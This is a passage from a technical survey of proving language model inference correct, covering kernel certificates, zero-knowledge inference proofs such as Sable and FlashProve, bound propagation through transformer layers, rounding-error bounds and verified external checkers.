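The trace also limits working memory, and packing removes the need to split the layers into rows. A theorem about one layer and one token covers 50 million weights and needs about 600 MB, compared with about 960 GB without packing. A packed 1,000-token pass becomes 16,000 layer theorems that take about 3 seconds each (derived).

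None of this reduces the matrix arithmetic, because the kernel computes the same products with or without the trace. An activation trace hardly counts as a certificate under the definition above.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some steps of a forward pass have certificates. If a program supplies q as the whole-number quotient of a by b, the checker only has to confirm that q·b ≤ a < (q + 1)·b. This takes one multiplication, one addition and two comparisons instead of a long division, which helps in a kernel whose integers are defined in the logic. Lean's kernel has built-in division, so there the certificate replaces one fast call with four.

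Square roots are a better case, because they are not among the functions that Lean's kernel passes to GMP. Normalisation needs the square root of a sum of squares. For 2,048 activations with a typical size of 70, the sum is about 10,000,000 (derived). Newton's method, starting from 4,096, goes through 3,268 and 3,163 to 3,162, and needs one more step to find that the value no longer falls. Each of the four steps takes a division, an addition, a halving and a comparison, which makes 16 operations. With 3,162 as the certificate, the kernel checks that

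3,162² = 9,998,244 ≤ 10,000,000 < 10,004,569 = 3,163²

and is finished after five.

Bounds on exponentials work similarly. An untrusted program can choose how many terms of a series to use and how to round them, and the kernel can then apply a general theorem about the series and check an inequality between integers. George and colleagues allow outside tools to supply rigorous bounds of this kind, and they mark where the framework relies on them.

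A certificate can also shorten the check of a mixture-of-experts router. Sorting 896 scores to find the top 16 takes roughly 8,800 comparisons. If the certificate names the 16 experts and the lowest score among them, checking it takes one comparison per expert, or 896, apart from ties (derived).

But these steps are a tiny part of the work. The billion-parameter transformer needs 33 square roots per token, two for each layer and one at the end. Certificates for all of them would save about 2 seconds of a 14-hour packed pass at the central rate (derived). The exponentials in that pass come from a table with 256 entries. The kernel would need at most 256 certified bounds per model, and only to prove a theorem relating the table to true exponentials.

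### Every weight has to be read

There is a limit to how much work any certificate can save on the matrix products themselves. Take again the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), the input (5, 6) and the outputs 21 and 34. Suppose a checker accepts these outputs without reading the 4. If the 4 is changed to a 5, the second output should be 40. But the certificate and everything else the checker reads are the same, so it still wrongly accepts 34.

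The same argument covers any matrix W and input x. If a checker skips the weight Wᵢⱼ and xⱼ is not zero, changing that weight changes output i, but the checker can't detect the change. A checker that never accepts a false product must therefore read every weight that a non-zero input multiplies. For one token, that means nearly all the active parameters in a typical transformer.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

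- The checker is deterministic and must never be wrong. A randomised checker may skip weights if it can tolerate a small soundness error, which is the probability of accepting a false claim.
- The claim is about the exact product. After rounding to 8 bits, a small change in one weight may leave the output as it was, so the argument applies only to weights whose possible changes are large enough to show.
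- The weights can be any numbers in their range. If a short formula generated them, the checker could read the formula.
- Nobody has done trusted preprocessing. A kernel that already has a theorem about the weights, for instance that a certain block is all zeros, doesn't have to read that block again.

Packing is already fairly close to this limit for a single token. A billion packed weights occupy 3.5 GB, which a processor could read in 0.35 seconds at 10 GB per second (assumed). The packed products take about 3 seconds at the central rate (derived), so a better deterministic certificate could speed up this part of the check by a factor of 10 at most.

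A certificate can save more work on longer texts, because the checker has to read each weight only once, however many tokens there are, while direct computation uses each weight once per token. Random matrix checks, which belong with sampling methods, exploit this difference.

### Proofs that are shorter than the computation

Succinct cryptographic proofs avoid the limit by relaxing two of its assumptions, since someone processes the weights in advance and the checker accepts a very small chance of error. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies three building blocks that most of these systems share: commitments, the sumcheck protocol and lookups.

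A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large set of data. In hash-based systems, the prover encodes the weights with some redundancy, hashes the result piece by piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Publishing that last hash fixes all the weights. The prover can later reveal a few pieces and show that they match the published hash, but can't substitute others without finding two inputs with the same hash.

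Sumcheck reduces a long sum to a single term. Suppose the prover claims that the weights (3, 1, 2, 4) and the inputs (5, 6, 1, 2) have the dot product 31. The method cuts both lists in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second:

weights: (3 − t, 1 + 3t)  inputs: (5 − 4t, 6 − 4t)

At t = 0 these are the first halves and at t = 1 the second halves. Their dot product is 21 − 3t − 8t², and the prover sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 21 and 10, add up to 31, then picks a random t, say 2. The polynomial equals −17 there, so the remaining claim is that (1, 7) and (−3, −2) have the dot product −17. These vectors have half as many entries as the original ones. One more round leaves one number from the weights and one from the inputs.

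A prover who claimed 32 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of t, so a random t almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The last number from the weights depends on all four of them, and the prover uses the commitment to show that this number is right without the verifier reading the weights.

Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that draws these random values from a set of about 2¹²⁴ elements. A sum of 32,768 products takes 15 rounds, and the chance that a false claim survives them is at most 30 in 2¹²⁴ (derived). Sable's prime is just under 2³¹, so a sum that grew too large would wrap around and could make a wrong result look right. This is the same danger as slot overflow in packing, and Solberg deals with it the same way, by proving a bound for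 every sum.

Lookups handle steps that are awkward to write as sums of products, such as exponentials. A table lists the valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair in the computation is in the table. In Sable, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens.

The prover derives each random value by hashing everything sent so far, and the verifier later repeats the hashing, so the two do not need to interact.

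### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, zkLLM showed that such proofs were possible for models with billions of parameters. Xia and colleagues list a proving time of 803 seconds for a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor, with a proof under 200 kB. In measurements reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a 183 kB proof for Llama-2-7B, and verification took 2.36 seconds.

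The results published in 2025 were for smaller models or slower hardware. According to Xia and colleagues, the system that Qu, Sun and colleagues describe in *zkGPT* took 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 on an ordinary server. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one core, but notes that the preprint doesn't describe its experimental setup. At 150 seconds per token, the rate is about 53 million multiply-adds per second, only 2.6 times the average rate estimated earlier for a packed pass in the kernel (derived).

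Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which handles the 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model Llama 4 Maverick. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a batch of 24 requests takes about 221 seconds on one H100. The start-up Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B. According to noze, the company labels this an alpha result.

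| System | Model | Proving speed (measured) | Hardware | Proof size (measured) | Multiply-adds proved per second (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 s | A100 | under 200 kB | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million | about 32 tokens in 21.8 s | CPU server | – | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | H100 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 1.6 × 10¹² |
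| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, 16 billion active | 24 × 1,024 tokens in about 221 s | H100 | 18.78 MB per request | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | RTX PRO 6000 | 134.8 MiB | 1.4 × 10¹² |

The last column is active parameters times tokens, divided by the time, so it leaves out attention. The three systems from 2026 all reach 40 to 55 times zkLLM's rate, partly because they ran on newer hardware.

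Solberg calculates that Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. For the same pass, the kernel would need about 42 years on one core without packing, or 76 days and $114 with it. These kernel figures are derived and omit the extra attention needed for a longer text. But proving is still much more expensive than running the model, by a factor of 41 to 50 for Sable, according to Solberg. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

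FlashProve takes a further 39 minutes to commit to Maverick's weights, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Checking a FlashProve proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread, and checking Sable's takes 19 seconds on one core (measured).

A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, the random choices in sampling and the rule for stopping. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof, by default, establishes only that one token is the model's top choice after a given text. However, FlashProve keeps the weights secret, while each Sable proof reveals a little about them. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal all the weights, so Sable is suitable only for open models.

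Both systems still prove statements about an integer version of the model, as a kernel would. Solberg found that Sable's version has the same top choice for the next token as the 16-bit floating-point original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. On two Qwen3 models, scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test stay within 1.7 points of the original. The integer model's ability is therefore only slightly different, but over a long reply it will usually produce different words. A company that wants its proofs to match its product has to serve the integer version. Solberg's software for doing this generates text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit format when handling 32 requests at a time.

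### What the kernel could conclude

A verifier is a program, so a kernel can run it by reduction. Let V be Sable's verifier, C the commitment and π the proof file. The kernel could then check the theorem V(C, x, y, π) = true with `rfl`.

Most of the cost that can be estimated is hashing. For 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's verifier calls the core of the BLAKE3 hash function 4.2 million times. One call takes about 1,700 operations on natural numbers, or 8 milliseconds at the central rate, so the hashing would take about 10 hours (derived). The rest of the verifier's work is harder to estimate. If each machine instruction in the 19-second check became one natural-number operation in the kernel, the whole check would take about a week (derived), which is still less than a tenth of the 76 days for the packed pass.

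Packing would also help with the hashing. BLAKE3 uses only additions, exclusive-ors and rotations of 32-bit words, so many independent calls could share one large integer. But about a million calls must run one after another, because each random value depends on the messages before it, and these calls would still take more than 2 hours (derived).

The resulting theorem states only that the check accepted, which is weaker than N(W, x) = y. False claims also have accepting proofs, although nobody can feasibly find them. In Solberg's analysis, each forgery attempt succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰³, but there are vastly more than 2¹⁰³ possible files of 134.8 MiB. An axiom that every accepted claim is true would therefore almost certainly be false and would make Lean inconsistent, even if no one ever found the contradiction.

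One could instead state as a hypothesis of the theorem that this one accepted claim is true. This is logically harmless, but the kernel doesn't check the step from acceptance to truth. That step rests on the cryptographic assumption that whoever made the proof couldn't have forged it.

A formal soundness proof only partly closes this gap. Such proofs usually treat the hash function as a perfectly random function, called a random oracle. BLAKE3 is a fixed program, so a theorem about a random oracle does not strictly apply to the verifier that the kernel runs.

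Another difficulty is that V never reads W, so the theorem is about whatever weights someone committed to. To prove that C commits to a particular set of weights, the kernel has to recompute C from them. For Qwen2.5-32B that means at least 4 billion calls to BLAKE3, or about a year on one core at the central rate without packing (derived). The limit from the previous argument therefore applies again, but the kernel has to read the weights once per model instead of once per pass. If the model is open, anyone can also recompute C outside the kernel in far less time, but they then have to trust the program's result.

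### Verified verifiers

A mistake in the verifier could make it accept a false claim even if the cryptography is sound. Several groups have therefore formalised proof systems, mostly in Lean.

Much of this work deals with the components. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes ArkLib, a Lean library with formal versions of sumcheck and of FRI, a test that hash-based systems use on committed data. These versions describe the protocols mathematically, so a separate proof has to connect them to running code. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal used the model to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds secrecy to proof systems of this family and whose paper has thirty pages of new arguments. The Lean proofs establish that these theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions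 are right.

*Isabelle/STARK* (2026) connects a soundness proof to an executable verifier in Isabelle, but only for one fixed statement and in a random-oracle model. Rocq seems to have no comparable verifier for neural networks.

FlashProve comes closest to what a kernel would need. It has a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean. According to Pogorelec, Lean proofs show that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but that doesn't prove the C++ code correct. The developers also don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running programs match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

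*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) goes further in one respect by covering models that run in ordinary floating point. Its proof system checks only a random sample of the computation. The 28 Lean modules include executable verifiers and never use `native_decide`, so their theorems don't depend on Lean's compiler. Some of the theory is unfinished, including part of the argument that the faster version of the prover keeps the weights secret.

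Nobody appears to have run either Lean verifier by reduction on a proof about a large model. Doing so might require rewriting the verifier first, because programs that process files of many megabytes normally keep them in arrays, which are slow to read inside Lean's kernel.

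## Can bounds be checked one layer at a time?

The methods so far each establish the output for a single input. To prove something about a set of inputs, the kernel needs a description of the set that it can carry through the network. The simplest description is a box, which gives every value a lower and an upper limit. Interval bound propagation computes a new box after each layer, and the last box bounds the output scores.

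### A box through a layer

Let a box have centre c and radius r, so that input j lies between cⱼ − rⱼ and cⱼ + rⱼ. After a linear layer with weights W and bias b, the smallest box that holds every possible output has

centre = W·c + b

radius = |W|·r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the kernel only has to apply it to the two ends of each interval.

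If the neuron with weights 3 and −2 and bias 1 has inputs 4 ± 1 and 5 ± 1, its weighted sum has centre 3 and radius 3·1 + 2·1 = 5. The sum therefore lies between −2 and 8, and the output between 0 and 8. These limits are exact for a single neuron; for example, inputs of 5 and 4 give 8.

The centre and the radius each take one multiply-add per weight. For the 784-512-512-10 network, checking a theorem about every image in the box therefore takes 1.34 million multiply-adds, or 13 seconds at the central rate (derived). Packing works as before, except that |W| doesn't need an offset. A packed 1,000-token pass through the billion-parameter transformer would take about 30 hours instead of 14 and still cost less than $2 (derived).

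Layers are easy to join. Suppose `step₁` proves that f₁ maps every point of box B₀ into B₁, and `step₂` proves the same for f₂, B₁ and B₂. Then the combined proof is one line:

```
theorem both (x) (hx : x ∈ B₀) : f₂ (f₁ x) ∈ B₂ :=
  step₂ (f₁ x) (step₁ x hx)
```

George and colleagues' verifier checks bounds one operation at a time. Each operation has a rule for boxes and a proof that the rule is sound, and induction over the order of the operations extends soundness to the whole graph. These proofs are written once. For a particular network, the kernel then evaluates the boxes and compares numbers.

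### Why boxes widen

The trouble is that a box doesn't record how values depend on each other. Let every layer multiply two values by

W = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

This matrix is its own inverse, so after 64 layers the output equals the input and has the same radius. But every entry of |W| is 1/√2, so interval bound propagation multiplies the radius by √2 at each layer. After 64 layers, the computed radius is too large by a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 billion (derived).

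The box after one layer gives the correct range for each of the two outputs separately. Either one can reach √2 times the original radius, but they can't both do so at once. The next layer's calculation includes that impossible combination, and the error compounds in later layers.

The radius grows faster in wider layers. If each weight has size 1/√n, where n is the width, activations stay roughly the same size from layer to layer, but each matrix multiplies the radius by √n, or about 45 at width 2,048 (derived). In an 8-bit integer model, an uncertainty of one unit would become 45 units after one matrix and fill the whole 8-bit range after two, so from then on the kernel would prove only that each activation is an 8-bit number.

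### Linear bounds

CROWN and related methods keep more information by bounding each neuron's value between two linear functions of the network's inputs. Linear layers combine these functions with the signs of their coefficients intact. In the 64-layer example, CROWN multiplies the matrices together before taking absolute values, so it finds the true radius.

The bounds lose precision only at the non-linear steps. If the input to a ReLU ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower bound is a line through the origin with some slope α between 0 and 1.

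For example, let x range from −1 to 1 and take ReLU(x) − x, whose true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2 because it bounds the two occurrences of x separately. With linear bounds, the upper limit is (x + 1)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2, which is at most 1. The lower limit is αx − x, where α is a slope we can choose. It is 0 if α = 1 but can fall to −1 if α = 0. The bounds are therefore exact here when α = 1, and a version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes.

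Linear bounds take more work than intervals because they require multiplying matrices by matrices instead of matrices by vectors. In the 784-512-512-10 network, linear bounds on the second hidden layer alone take 2 × 512 × 512 × 784 ≈ 411 million multiply-adds. The whole calculation takes about 310 times as much work as intervals, or 70 minutes per image at the central rate. Using intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the ten scores takes about 80 seconds. All these figures are derived.

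This is much harder for a transformer because attention connects the tokens. A 1,000-token text at width 2,048 has about 2 million input values, and each layer has as many outputs. Full linear bounds for one layer could need 4.2 trillion coefficients for the upper bounds and the same number for the lower bounds (derived).

### Thirty cases in Lean

George and colleagues tested these methods on 30 cases, each pairing a network that classifies handwritten digits with a property to prove. The cases follow the format of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers.

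| Method | Where it ran | Cases certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | compiled Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | compiled Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with adjusted slopes | compiled Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | external program, CPU | 13 of 30, as candidates | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | external program, GPU | 13 of 30, as candidates | 7.67 s |

All of these figures are measured. The external optimiser proposes bounds, and George and colleagues trust them only after a Lean checker has replayed them.

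The Lean runs used Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, which the kernel can't evaluate. The six certified cases therefore depend on the compiler and on rounding not having moved a bound in the wrong direction.

The digit classifier described at the beginning does far better, with 318 certificates, because it has only one layer, so looseness can't build up. Its compiled checker takes 0.032 milliseconds per image on average (measured). With integer weights, a kernel could repeat the interval calculation for all 360 test images in about 5 seconds (derived).

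Bound propagation can fail to certify a property that is true. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) calls it "sound but incomplete" and brackets the unknown true radius between the largest radius the verifier certifies and the smallest at which an attack succeeds. On a small ReLU network, CROWN found the same radius as a complete solver. No complete solver was available for the paper's softmax network, so only the attacks indicate how loose the bounds are there.

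### A proved drift of 5,100

Bounds can also cover rounding error, the difference between a network's results in exact arithmetic and in floating point. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* proves such a bound for a trained 784-512-512-10 network that labels 97.8% of digits correctly.

The theorem assumes that each operation has a relative error of at most u. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic satisfies this with u = 2⁻²⁴, except for extremely small numbers. The bound holds for any order of summation, since compilers rearrange sums freely. The theorem also assumes that no weight exceeds 0.6 in absolute value, and the largest in the trained network is 0.52.

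Under these assumptions, no output score can drift by more than 5,100. The measured drift is 0.000016, about 300 million times smaller.

A rough calculation shows where the 5,100 comes from. If pixels range from 0 to 1 (assumed) and every weight is 0.6, a first-layer neuron can reach 784 × 0.6 ≈ 470. The second layer can then reach about 144,500 and the scores about 44 million. Rounding adds a relative error of about (784 + 512 + 512) × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.011%, which is about 4,800 on a score of 44 million (derived). The theorem is therefore mostly about networks whose weights are all large and have the same sign, which training doesn't produce.

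According to the same source, anything deeper than a toy network needs "a-posteriori certificates", which are bounds computed after a run, around that run's activations.

### Bounds around recorded activations

The activation traces from the previous section provide the centres for such bounds. Let aₖ be the exact activations after layer k and âₖ the ones that an untrusted program recorded. The kernel maintains an error vector eₖ, with a proof that each entry of aₖ is within eₖ of the recorded one. For each layer it does the following:

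1. It applies the layer exactly to the recorded input âₖ₋₁.
2. It compares the result with the recorded output âₖ and calls the difference, without its sign, ρₖ.
3. It sets eₖ = |Wₖ|·eₖ₋₁ + ρₖ, rounding up where necessary.

The formula remains valid if the layer ends with ReLU, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

Suppose the neuron with weights 3 and −2 has recorded inputs 4 and 5, each within 0.01 of the exact value, and a recorded output of 3.02. The kernel computes 3, so ρ is 0.02. The input errors contribute at most (3 + 2) × 0.01 = 0.05, so the exact output is within 0.07 of 3.02.

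This takes two multiply-adds per weight, the same as interval bound propagation. Starting with e₀ = 0 gives a claim about one input, while a positive radius extends the claim to every input in a box. The check makes no assumption about the hardware, because ρ covers whatever the graphics processor did.

Checking bounds one layer at a time also avoids most of the extra computation that floating point requires. The recorded values only have to be near the exact ones, so the untrusted program can round them to a fixed number of binary digits. The kernel then works with integers and can use packing again, provided that the weights also fit a common scale or the proof allows for the error from rounding them. This establishes a tolerance claim about the network in real arithmetic, without the factor of 25 for simulating floats.

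For the digit network, a plausible bound is about 0.0007 if ρ is 10⁻⁶ in each layer and the absolute values of the weights going into a neuron sum to 25, which is typical of random initial weights (derived). This bound is 7 million times smaller than 5,100 and about 40 times the measured drift.

Depth is still a problem because each layer multiplies the error bound by |W|. If each matrix multiplies the bound by 45, a bound of 10⁻⁷ exceeds 1 after five matrices (derived).

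Linear bounds can help here too. If no ReLU input can change sign within the error box, a ReLU network is linear inside the box. Let gₖ be the gradient of the top score's lead over another score, meaning the amount by which the lead changes per unit change in each activation of layer k. The exact lead then differs from the recorded one by at most

Σₖ |gₖ|·ρₖ

One backward pass computes all the gₖ, with about one multiply-add per weight. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* reports measurements in which rounding changed none of 29.5 million signs, so the condition probably holds for most small networks. But the kernel has to prove the condition for every hidden neuron, which requires the vectors eₖ, and these grow too fast in a deep network.

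### Attention

Transformers also have steps that multiply uncertain values by each other. In self-attention, linear bounds have to pass through two matrix products and a softmax, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes. The scores are products of queries and keys, both of which depend on the input. If a query value is q ± s and a key value is k ± t, their product can differ from q·k by

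|q|·t + |k|·s + s·t

The last term is negligible for small boxes, but once both radii exceed 1 it makes the next box grow even faster.

The softmax itself can be bounded exactly. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) finds the smallest possible softmax-weighted average over a box of attention scores and proves that this minimum occurs at a corner of the box. A box for K scores has 2ᴷ corners, but after sorting the coefficients, only K + 1 of them need to be checked.

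Suppose three exponentiated scores each lie between 1 and 2, and the values to be averaged are 0, 1 and 2. The four candidates are

- all low: (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1
- first one high: (0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75
- first two high: (0 + 2 + 2)/5 = 0.8
- all high: (0 + 2 + 4)/6 = 1

so the minimum is 0.75. Bounding each softmax weight separately gives only 0.6, because each weight can be as low as 1/5.

A kernel could check a claimed minimum τ without sorting, by verifying that Σⱼ (vⱼ − τ)·yⱼ is never negative, where vⱼ are the values and yⱼ the exponentiated scores. Each term is smallest at one end of its interval, so the check takes one pass over the scores. With τ = 0.75, the terms are −1.5, 0.25 and 1.25, which sum to exactly 0 (derived).

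In Rezazadeh and Davoodi's experiments, the exact method raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% on a small attention model that tells 0s from 1s. With all ten digits and a smaller box, the share rose from 3.3% to 12.9%. On selected small attention models, the exact method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and a search that keeps splitting the box took 268 to 395 seconds.

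But the certified share fell quickly as the number of tokens grew. In a test on synthetic attention problems, it was 18% with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more. The method already gives the best bound possible from a box of scores, so any improvement has to come from tracking how the scores depend on each other. The proofs assume real arithmetic, while most of the experiments ran in ordinary floating point, so a kernel proof would also need to round the bounds outwards.

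### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales every vector, which stops boxes from growing without limit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the squares of d normalised values add up to d. Since the values also average zero, none can exceed √(d − 1), whatever happened in earlier layers.

At width 2,048, the limit works out to 45 before the layer's learned scaling, while a typical normalised value is about 1. A bound that has reached this limit is finite but gives almost no information about the input.

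Zhang and colleagues get tighter bounds by describing each set with polynomials, which keeps products of queries and keys exact. Their results for the first layer are fully analytical. In GPT-2 small, they examined two attention heads that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated words. With a perturbation of 0.0005, they could certify that one head keeps its main target in all 60 test sentences, but that the other does in only one sentence (measured). The second head may still keep its target in some of the other 59, where the bounds were too loose to tell.

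For deeper layers, they replace the preceding layers by a linear approximation plus a remainder. A rigorous formula for the remainder exists, but in their runs they use a tighter estimate from random samples, multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a kernel couldn't accept a sampled estimate as a proof.

The method is also slow. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, it takes about 2,700 seconds per sample and certifies 41.1% of the attention targets, while sampling and attacks suggest that up to 90.9% are stable (measured). The number of columns in the linear approximation implies that each sample had only eight tokens (derived).

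### Rounding error in a whole transformer

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derive a rounding bound for a complete transformer. Each layer has two blocks, one for attention and one feed-forward, and each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The error after a block is at most

Λ × (error before the block) + Ψ

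where Ψ is the new rounding error and Λ is 1 plus a term that grows with the weights and shrinks as the residual stream gets larger. The stream matters because normalisation divides by its size, which also scales down any error in it.

The bound therefore grows exponentially with depth if the stream stays the same size, but only polynomially if the stream grows in proportion to depth. Making the weights smaller in proportion to depth would keep the error bounded in every case, but according to Budzinskiy and colleagues this impedes training, so developers avoid it.

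The paper also tests GPT-2 XL and calls its worst-case bound "practically vacuous" because the weights are so large, although the measured error grows slowly. The derivation drops second-order terms and assumes that the residual stream never gets too small, and a formal proof would have to deal with both.

Other results suggest that attention is not especially sensitive. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) shows that, to first order, softmax at least halves the overall size of an error in the scores. *LampAttention* (2026) separates the error of the final division in softmax into new rounding and errors inherited from the exponentials. The general bound on the new rounding grows with the number of terms, which would be a concern for long texts. However, trained models usually concentrate attention on a few tokens, so here too a bound around the actual values is far tighter than one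 for all possible values. Budzinskiy and colleagues calculate that if only 100 of a million tokens matter, the error is about 140 rounding units instead of a million.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate error bound for each operator, such as one matrix product or one softmax, using its actual inputs. It doesn't chain these bounds together, so they don't grow with depth. For softmax, it follows the error through the subtraction of the maximum, the exponentials, the sum and the division, adding each step's new rounding error to the error carried over from earlier steps.

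Even these local bounds are loose. On the Qwen3-8B model, most are between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², while measured differences between graphics processors are between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

Local bounds also don't guarantee the final answer. Yao and colleagues let an attacker alter the result of every operator while staying within its bound. With worst-case bounds, the attacker changed Qwen3-8B's next token to a chosen one in 6.4% to 12.6% of attempts, depending on how unlikely that token was at first. With tighter bounds that treat rounding errors as random, the measured success rate was at most 2.4%. A kernel theorem without assumptions about randomness would need the worst-case bounds. Yao and colleagues also ignore the rounding error in computing the bounds. A kernel could avoid that error by using integers.

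### When layer bounds add up

For layer bounds to give a theorem about a deep transformer, several conditions have to hold.

- Each layer's output box must lie inside the box that the next layer's theorem assumes. This takes two comparisons per value.
- All the layers must use the same arithmetic. A bound for real numbers doesn't apply to a layer that rounds, unless the box includes the rounding error.
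- Every side condition must hold throughout the box. For example, the vector that normalisation divides by must stay away from zero, unless the proof falls back on the general limit of √(d − 1).
- In a mixture-of-experts model, the router must pick the same experts for every point in the box. Otherwise the proof has to cover each possible selection.
- The final error must be less than half the top score's lead, so that no other token can overtake it.

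The last condition limits how much each block can amplify an error. Suppose the top score leads by 1 and the only error is 10⁻⁷ at the start (both assumed). The billion-parameter transformer has 32 blocks, so the average amplification must stay below 1.62 per block. For Kimi K3, with 93 layers and 186 blocks, it must stay below 1.09. If the starting error is instead an input box of radius 0.001, the limit for the smaller model falls to 1.21 (all derived). Interval bounds grow by a factor of about 45 per matrix, far above these limits, and linear bounds that might be tight enough are too large to compute in full.

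A box must also contain inputs that someone cares about. Text consists of separate tokens, unlike pixels, which can vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues perturb the vectors that represent tokens by 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so their boxes contain no text other than the original. A box that included even one changed word would need a radius roughly 14 to 33 times as large (derived), and most of the points in it would not correspond to any text.

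## What does a verified checker outside the kernel buy?

A verified external checker runs as machine code, so it avoids nearly all of the kernel's overhead. A proof written beforehand guarantees that it accepts only true claims.

### One proof, many runs

Someone first writes the checker as a function in the proof assistant's language and proves that acceptance implies the claim. A compiler then turns the function into a program, which can check any number of certificates. The square-root certificate described earlier is a small example:

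```
def check (a q : Nat) : Bool :=
  decide (q * q ≤ a) && decide (a < (q + 1) * (q + 1))

theorem check_sound (a q : Nat) (h : check a q = true) :
    q * q ≤ a ∧ a < (q + 1) * (q + 1) := by
  simpa [check] using h

example := check_sound 10000000 3162 rfl
example := check_sound 10000000 3162 (by native_decide)
```

The theorem `check_sound` holds for all a and q, so it only has to be proved once. The first example evaluates `check` by reduction in the kernel, and the second runs it as compiled code. A third option is to turn `check` into a separate program and run it outside Lean. The program then only prints its result, which *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) calls a verdict. A verdict may be convincing, but nobody can use it as a lemma in a larger proof.

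For a forward pass, the checker would read the weights, the input and the claimed output, recompute each layer in integers, and compare.

### What each route adds to the trusted computing base

With `native_decide`, users have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, as well as every annotation that replaces a Lean function with faster code. If a replacement gives a different answer from the original function, it can lead to a proof of a false statement. According to Lean's reference manual, honest uses inside established tactics are generally trustworthy because the extra code is fixed and vetted. Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide`, as Kim Morrison points out in *Automated verification of native_decide*, a discussion that GasStationManager (2025) started.

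Lean's developers don't plan to verify the compiler. Henrik Böving explains in the same discussion that they would have to repair the proofs whenever they changed the compiler, and he suggests a separate, trustworthy engine for computation instead.

CakeML, a functional programming language, has a compiler that was proved correct in HOL4, a proof assistant related to Isabelle. *CakeML: A Verified Implementation of ML* describes a translator that turns a HOL4 function into CakeML source code and proves that the two behave the same way. The compiler then produces machine code for one of six processor architectures. Combining these proofs with the checker's soundness theorem gives a theorem about the machine code itself.

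CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists what users still have to trust: the definitions of the input format and of the problem, the model of the processor and its surroundings, and HOL4. They don't have to trust the large-number library or the memory management, because the proofs cover both. The organisers of the annual SAT competitions, in which programs solve logical formulas, use two CakeML checkers to audit the results.

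| Where the checker runs | Main additions to the trusted computing base | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, by reduction | none beyond the kernel and GMP | theorem that other kernels can recheck |
| Compiled Lean, through `native_decide` | Lean's compiler and runtime, replacement code | theorem with an extra axiom |
| OCaml program exported from Coq | the export tool, OCaml's compiler and libraries, file parser | verdict |
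| CakeML binary built in HOL4 | processor model, input definitions, any unverified parser | verdict |

Every row also depends on the hardware and on a correct statement of the claim.

### FloVer in HOL4, Coq and machine code

*A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (Becker, Zyuzin and colleagues, 2017) reports timings for the same kind of check in several of these settings. Its checker, FloVer, confirms bounds on the rounding error of short arithmetic programs. A certificate gives a range and an error bound for every intermediate result. For an addition, FloVer adds the errors of the two inputs to the largest possible new rounding error, and checks that the certificate's bound is at least that large.

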